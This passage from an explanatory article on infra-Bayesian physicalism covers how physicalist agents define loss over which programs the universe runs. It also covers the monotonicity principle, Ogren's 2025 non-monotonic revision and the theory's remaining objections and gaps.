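Here $\xi$ is a distribution over policies. If a policy drawn at random from $\xi$ has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10 bits. There is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI that scores highest, because AIXI isn't computable and so there is no finite program to look for in the universe.

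### Values that depend on computations

A Cartesian agent's reward depends on what it observes. A physicalist agent can't simply define its goals in terms of physical states, because different hypotheses describe those states in different terms. An agent that wants paperclips would need rules for recognising a paperclip among quantum fields, and those rules would have the same problems as bridge rules.

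Physicalism therefore defines the loss in terms of which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent cares about its own program, and might have a low loss if the universe runs that program with the experience of a warm bath as its input. An agent that cares about other people can highly value programs that represent happy people, even if it never observes them. Another agent might want gliders, which are moving patterns in the cellular automaton Game of Life. This agent cares about programs that calculate how the automaton develops, and a history with many gliders counts as real if the universe runs the calculations that produce it.

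For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel define the loss as

$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h}\;\max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\,h}\;L(d)$$

where $h$ runs over the histories the agent has actually experienced, $d$ over the complete lives that begin with $h$, and $L(d)$ is the ordinary loss of such a life. If two copies of the agent live to the end, with losses of 0.2 and 0.7, the total is 0.2, because only the copy that is better off counts. If an agent's life ends early, the formula assumes the worst possible continuation.

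In the universe with the noisy lamp, suppose the agent's loss is 0 if it flips the switch, and 1 if it doesn't or if its program doesn't run. If its policy is to flip the switch, then in the worst case its program has a 0.4 probability of not running, so the expected loss is 0.4. If its policy is not to flip the switch, the loss is always 1. The agent therefore flips the switch, although it isn't sure that it exists in this universe.

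An agent with values of this kind can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan asked about one world that follows quantum mechanics but contains a simulation of classical physics, and another where the two are reversed. Kosoy agreed that the agent has no preference between them if the same programs run in both. She said one may find this objectionable, or find it liberating because it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation.

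### What physicalism takes from Turing reinforcement learning

| | Turing reinforcement learning | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about programs | About outputs, some of which may be left open | The same, and also about which programs the universe runs |
| What else a hypothesis describes | What passes through the two interfaces | The state or history of the universe |
| The agent | Outside the world | A program the universe may run |
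| What the agent cares about | Rewards it observes | Which programs run, and their outputs |

Kosoy told Filan that physicalism uses Turing reinforcement learning's treatment of logical uncertainty and adds nothing to it. She also thinks that researchers can study self-improvement in simple models without physicalism, and that they need physicalism mainly for questions about the prior, such as bridge rules and the agent's own existence.

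Kosoy and Appel translated the hypothesis of a Cartesian agent with a computer into a physicalist one, and proved that every policy has the same expected loss under both. The proof assumes that the computer reports true outputs and that the programs it runs are unrelated to the agent. If the agent simulates itself on the computer, the two theories differ. A Cartesian agent treats the simulation as one more output to read, while a selfish physicalist agent expects to have the simulated experiences.

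A Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism, as one more hypothesis about its observations. To state this hypothesis, it must refer to its own program. AIXI can't do this, because it has no finite program. But Kosoy pointed out to Filan that an agent with a computer may be able to run a short version of its own code and refer to that. For example, if AIXI had a computer that could solve the halting problem, a short program on it could implement AIXI. She added that an agent would still have some advantages if it started out as a physicalist, and that she remained somewhat confused about the question.

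### When running more programs can never be worse

In the 2021 version of the theory, an agent can be certain that the universe is running a program, but never that it isn't, because the bridge transform always allows the possibility that more programs are running. Even when the lamp doesn't depend on the program at all, the program might be running somewhere else.

This limits the goals the agent can have. Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can choose whether to switch on a machine that runs the program. Even if it leaves the machine off, the program might be running anyway, so both choices have a worst-case loss of 1 and the agent has no reason to leave the machine off. If the program simulates a happy person and the losses are reversed, the agent does have a reason to switch the machine on, because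 that guarantees a loss of 0, while leaving it off has a worst-case loss of 1.

Under the resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, the loss for given outputs can never increase when more programs run. In an example Kosoy gave a reader, an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. A universe with neither experience must be the worst for it, and a universe with both must be the best, however much it dislikes red. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, and the existence of another copy of itself can never make things worse. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is always the destruction of everything it cares about, and the creation of another world can never make things worse.

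Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent's possibilities only ever to narrow as it learns more about the universe, and the principle follows from this. An agent may always discover a more detailed description of the universe, and the added detail may depend on programs that seemed not to be running. Kosoy's example is that something smaller than quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering people. The agent must therefore allow from the start for the possibility that such programs are running.

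People don't have such preferences, since they can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* discusses four responses. The one Kosoy and Appel considered most plausible is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, because they evolved without needing to be. Describing them may require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. The second is that the formalism is wrong. The third is that an agent can never be sure that death is the end. The possibility that something follows makes apparent death better than the worst case, so an agent that seems to prefer death to a terrible life may just doubt that it would really die. The fourth is to accept the consequences.

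They also argued that an AI with the principle built in might still serve a user who doesn't share it. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. But they found that an AI that has to satisfy several people might create a world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. In a review a year later, Kosoy called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

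### Hypotheses under which a program doesn't run

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), for which Kosoy devised the mathematics, removed the restriction. It defines a computationalist hypothesis directly in terms of answer sheets and the sets $\alpha$, without mentioning physical states. Such a hypothesis must satisfy two conditions much like those for the bridge transform. The actual sheet must be in $\alpha$, and if the hypothesis allows a sheet paired with a set $\alpha$, it must also allow every other sheet in $\alpha$ paired with that set. An agent therefore can't be sure that a program outputs 1 unless the universe is running it.

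Ogren then defines a conservative bridge transform. Of the cases the old transform allows, it keeps only those in which as little as possible is running. More precisely, it discards a distribution if enlarging its sets $\alpha$ would give a different distribution that the old transform also allows. It then adds whatever is needed to satisfy the two conditions and to make the set closed and convex. For the lamp that ignores the program, the program now counts as not running. For the noisy lamp, the probability that the program isn't running is now exactly 40%, whereas the old transform allowed any value up to 40%. An agent that wants to prevent a simulation of pain now has a reason to leave the machine off.

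Ogren proves that this transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, and that applying it again changes nothing. So the transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those under which certain programs don't run. A selfish agent with several copies also no longer has to care only about the best-off copy.

He proves further properties and presents them as weak evidence that the definition is natural. For example, suppose a machine starts program B only if program A outputs 0, and A can output only 0 or 1. Then any hypothesis under which B runs exactly when A outputs 0 must also imply that A runs. Mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist.

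However, with the new transform, ruling out possibilities in the original hypothesis can add possibilities to the result, which never happens with the old one. Ogren gives an example. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs and only one possible state of the universe. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes with certainty that the universe isn't running the program. If it then assumes that the output is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the program, which it had ruled out before.

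Kosoy and Appel had already considered a fix of this kind in 2021, and expected that losing this property would damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren's theorems aren't about learning, so they don't settle whether that expectation was right. An agent that knows nothing about a program is now confident that the program has no connection to the universe, which seems a poor starting point for discovering such connections.

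The revision also affects how the agent uses its computer. If a physicalist agent cares about a simulated person wherever the simulation runs, it must also care about those on its own machine. Running a program can then be bad by the agent's own values, even without hardware faults or hostile agents. Ogren suggests that the agent can avoid detailed simulations of suffering and instead use rough rules to narrow down what they would output. But he acknowledges that this caution may interfere with learning, and that one might have to exempt a single trusted computer.

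### Other objections

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* anticipates the objection that bridge rules can't be very hard to learn. If they take a thousand bits, AIXI's method of prediction should learn them after at most about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel reply that learning often takes much longer than the length of a hypothesis suggests, as with the password terminal. They add that even a good predictor may be left with a few hypotheses that differ only in rare but disastrous cases, and a simulator would choose such a case. Kosoy and Appel expect a physicalist agent to learn faster, but their reply doesn't show this and they have no theorem that does.

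Another reader asked what the physical states contribute, since the agent discards them once it knows which programs run. Kosoy conceded that one might be able to do without them, as Ogren's computationalist hypotheses later did. She thought they might still be needed for choosing a prior, because physics has a simple description in terms of physical states but may not have one in terms of programs alone.

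It is also unclear whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. If an agent's hypothesis includes the assumption that the output is 1, the bridge transform treats this output as settled by physics, whatever the lamp does. Which programs run then seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is also part of the universe, so when the agent learns the output, its physical state comes to depend on that output, and anyone who knows the agent is rational has to agree. They would like to turn this into a theorem about when two agents must agree. This might also help against simulators, because an AI and its user would then draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

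The examples so far assume that the universe is in some definite state, which is not how quantum mechanics describes it. Kosoy told Filan about a preliminary solution in which every measurable quantity has a value, with the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives, but the hypothesis leaves open how the values of different quantities are correlated. She believed she could show that the usual predictions follow, though she had worked out the details only for simple cases. Her argument used the monotonicity principle, under which the worst case is the one with the fewest programs running.

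The largest gap is still the lack of results about learning. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had proved no bounds on a physicalist agent's loss, but she thought very simple ones were within reach. For example, if the agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in without incurring any loss, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold if it can run a program and learn the output without incurring any loss. Ogren still calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in physicalism, and he wants to see a definition of regret for physicalist agents developed first.
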